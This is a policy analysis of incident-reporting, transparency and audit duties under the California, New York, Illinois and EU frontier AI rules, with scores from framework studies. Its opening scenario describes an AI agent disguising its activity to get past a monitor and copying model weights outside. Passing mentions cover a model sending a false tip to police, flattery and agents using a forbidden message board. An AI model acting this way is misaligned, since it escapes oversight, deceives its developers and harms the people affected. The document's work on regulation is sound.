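Suppose that a large developer has signed the European Code and does business in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its staff discover that an AI agent working inside the company has disguised its activity to get past a monitor and has copied the weights of a frontier model to an outside server. Nobody is hurt. The company closes the case on 29 May. It would have to file at least these reports:

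| Due date in 2028 | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 9 a.m. | Incident report | New York's oversight office |
| 9 March, 9 a.m. | Incident report | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| 11 March | First report | European AI Office |
| 21 March | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| 8 April | Progress report | European AI Office |
| 6 May | Progress report | European AI Office |
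| 28 July | Final report | European AI Office |

If the escape posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police. It would probably have to cover the episode in its next quarterly summaries to the three states, and it would have 30 days to publish any material change to its framework.

Seven reports to five public bodies are less work than the number suggests, because the state reports are short. On California's form, the company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items. One person could draft all three state reports in an afternoon, and the laws let the company amend them later. The European reports need much more work, because they must include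 an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. A company should do that analysis anyway, as Anthropic's second review of its break-ins showed.

Deciding whether an event counts takes more expert time than filling in the form. The three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two require an injury or death, caused by stolen weights in one case and by a model out of control in the other. The third requires that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The example meets only the fourth definition. If a human thief had copied the weights and nobody had been hurt, the company would have had to report it to the European AI Office within five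 days but not to any of the three states.

On this wording, the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have been a critical safety incident. The deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. Anthropic failed to notice a break-in from January until August, and even if the break-in had qualified, the company would not have missed any of the states' deadlines because of that delay. The laws therefore give companies a reason to report quickly what they find, but a much weaker reason to spend staff time looking. A company that searches millions of old records may create reporting duties for itself that a less careful competitor avoids.

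### Reports that come after the launch

The transparency reports do address a real problem, because outsiders have sometimes been unable to check what a company tested until many people were already using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o about three months after releasing the model.

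A company that publishes its test results after launching a model can launch without having to explain a weak test or an unexpected score, and its staff will be under pressure to move on to the next model. Late publication doesn't necessarily mean that the review was poor, since OpenAI's testers had finished testing GPT-4o before its launch.

SB 53 requires a company to publish the report by the time it releases the model. Calling a model experimental would probably not remove this deadline, since the law exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The new deadline puts the writing into the last weeks before a launch, when testers and the people who approve the model are busiest. The company can respond by starting earlier, delaying the launch or writing less. All three would be lawful as long as the report contains the required summaries, and writing less is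 the easiest.

The deadline also comes too late for risks from internal use, because a company does not have to publish a transparency report when it gives its own staff a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The state laws cover such use through the framework and the quarterly summaries, so a regulator might learn about a dangerous internal model weeks after employees began working with it.

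### Scores for twelve frameworks

The laws rely on the frameworks, so what companies have promised in them matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework could score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

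Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 removed its general commitment to pause.

Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20 per cent) and the best available practice (75 per cent). Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. On risk analysis, even the best available practice reached only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow mature governance practices from banking or aviation but have not done so, while good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If so, immature science is a much better excuse for weak risk analysis than for weak governance. The low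 governance scores could reflect limited staff time, but a large company already has most of the expertise it needs to write an internal audit or a risk committee into a policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a broader method, and its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including system cards, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven independent experts graded the areas they knew, and the Institute averaged their grades on the American grading scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Three companies failed, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33 despite being based in the EU.

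The Index offers some evidence that regulation influences what companies write. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks. But the reviewers found these frameworks weak, in some cases because they lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Several companies had also weakened earlier promises to pause.

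### Why a good score can hide a thin review

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework describes a process, not how well the process works. A company that promises to test every major model would get the same credit whether three people test each one for a day or 30 people test it for a month. The scores could therefore underrate a company that works carefully but publishes little, or overrate one that promises a lot but does not follow through. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

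Risk culture is especially hard to judge from a document. xAI scored 50 per cent on that criterion, more than most of its competitors, partly for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. The Index, which looked at a wider range of evidence a few months later, found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

A company can even score highly for a rule that makes its reviews worse. The South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for testing frequency because it promised to test its models every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. Anthropic had dropped the same three-month interval to make its tests more thorough. A reader comparing two published policies would need to know how many testers each company has to tell which interval leads to better testing.

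The Index comes closer to actual practice but still depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. To fill gaps in disclosure, it also sent companies a questionnaire, which included a question about roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five of the nine companies returned it, but the published answers contain only one number, "10+", from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or research areas instead, so the survey did not establish how many people do this work at the leading companies.

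### The case that the law protects safety staff

Citing the law was the most effective way for ethics workers to persuade managers, and a government order led Meta to add thousands of staff to its privacy programme. SB 53 lets people who review catastrophic risks make the same argument. If a manager wants to skip a test that the company's framework promises, the reviewer can point out that skipping it would break the law, and that falsely claiming to have run it would also be illegal.

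The laws also give reviewers some protection. California forbids retaliation against risk staff who report a substantial danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each complaint. In Illinois, companies must report such complaints to their officers and directors every quarter, except to those the complaint concerns. The researchers who worried about GPT-4o's flattery, or an engineer who saw AI agents using a forbidden message board, might have used such a channel to get past the person who first dismissed the warning, but only if the law covered a danger of that severity. These rules mainly increase reviewers' authority, but they may also save the time that staff without authority spend looking for allies.

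Legal duties may also help secure staff time for catastrophic-risk review, because the state laws give it the deadlines it lacked in the staffing example at the start. There is good evidence for the argument about leverage from neighbouring fields, but hardly any yet from AI companies, because California's law is less than a year old and the other two state laws have not taken effect.

### The case that the law rewards documents

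A regulator can see within minutes whether a company has published a report, but would need experts and weeks of access to judge the tests behind it. Companies therefore have reason to put their effort into what the regulator can easily see. In the staffing example, suppose the new reports take 15 of the 60 hours a week. Managers will protect those 15 hours, but the other 45, in which staff run the tests, are protected only to the extent that the framework commits the company to specific tests. If it commits the company only to "appropriate" testing, almost none of those 45 hours are protected. This could lead to symbolic compliance even in a company whose reviewers are sincere.

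The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but isn't required to make that framework demanding. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025, and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. California enacted SB 53 a month later. xAI may have anticipated the law, but the study does not establish why the company changed the wording.

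Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the company's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Keeping two documents allows a company to aim higher in its own policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. Staff may then be unable to cite the law to defend the more ambitious promises, although SB 53 still bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

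Which effect is stronger depends on how specific the duties are. Bamberger and Mulligan found that vague privacy law strengthened privacy officers, while detailed rules encouraged form-filling. The state AI laws are detailed about documents but vague about the quality of the tests, so they could have both effects. There are no public figures on how many hours staff spend complying with these laws, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have hired people for the new reports or taken the time from testing.

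### Audits of whole companies

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reporting to outside verification. How much the audit helps with limits on reviewers' time depends on what the auditor examines. Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, the auditor assesses compliance and internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. This directly covers those people's authority, and the auditor could also ask whether they have enough staff, though the text does not require it.

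Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that auditors examine the whole company, because poor decisions or weak security can cause harm even when a model passes its tests or is never released. Auditors would interview staff, read governance records and see how the company allocates its computing power. These sources could show whether a team had been taken off testing to meet another deadline, which a system card is unlikely to reveal.

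The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make a conclusion out of date within days.

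Outsiders with deep access can find things that companies miss, as METR did with Anthropic's internal monitoring. Burnat and Davidson, using a model, favour independent audit over other measures. But nobody has compared audited AI companies with similar unaudited ones. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that assess AI companies, rely largely on lessons from other industries.

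They also warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Anthropic's earlier policy provided for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave had criticised the same habit in reviews of military safety cases. An Illinois auditor who only confirms that the required documents exist would add to the staff's workload without testing whether the reviews are any good.

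Like outside testing, good audits take up company specialists' time. Audit firms also need people who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. If the firms recruit from the companies' own safety teams, audits could worsen the shortage they are supposed to expose. Brundage and colleagues say that training more auditors quickly is one of the most urgent tasks, along with accreditation and a body to supervise the auditors.

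### Internal auditors, reserved staff and shared forms

An internal audit department checks a company's work and usually reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. Seven of the 12 frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Meta, do not mention internal audit for AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, for placing its framework under the company's existing independent audit. The strongest argument for such a department is that its members are not responsible for launching products. The main evidence for it comes from the RAF, which lost its airworthiness auditors before the Nimrod accident, and there is no comparable evidence from AI companies. Internal auditors can easily establish whether a test of biological risk took place, but they would need a biologist's help to judge whether it was a good test.

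Reserving staff, as Williams and Freund proposed for Anthropic's roadmap, would deal with the shortage more directly. The European Code's requirement for appropriate resources is a weak version of this idea, because a company can argue about what is appropriate. The Code also recommends giving evaluators 20 business days, which is easier to check. The US government's testers got a quarter of that time with Claude Opus 4.6. California's list of ten required subjects sets no minimum number of people or days, and New York and Illinois largely copied the list.

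The evidence for reserved staffing is mostly cases where unprotected time disappeared. These cases show that the problem exists, but not that a staffing minimum would solve it, since a company could keep giving the team more work. Regulators could start by requiring companies to publish how many people test for catastrophic risks and how many days they had with each model. This would take very little staff time and would fill the gap left by the Index's questionnaire.

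Shared reporting formats would cut work that adds nothing to safety. The states have already taken steps towards this by accepting system cards as transparency reports, and New York may let companies meet its incident rule by following an equivalent federal one and sending the state a copy. Illinois also wants summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which could make it easier to compare companies. Nobody has measured how many hours common forms would save, so the case for them rests on how closely the laws overlap. In the worked example, one shared form would replace three short state reports but leave the four European ones. A common definition of a reportable incident would probably save more time, because alignment, security and legal specialists would not have to debate the same event under different rules while still trying to contain it.
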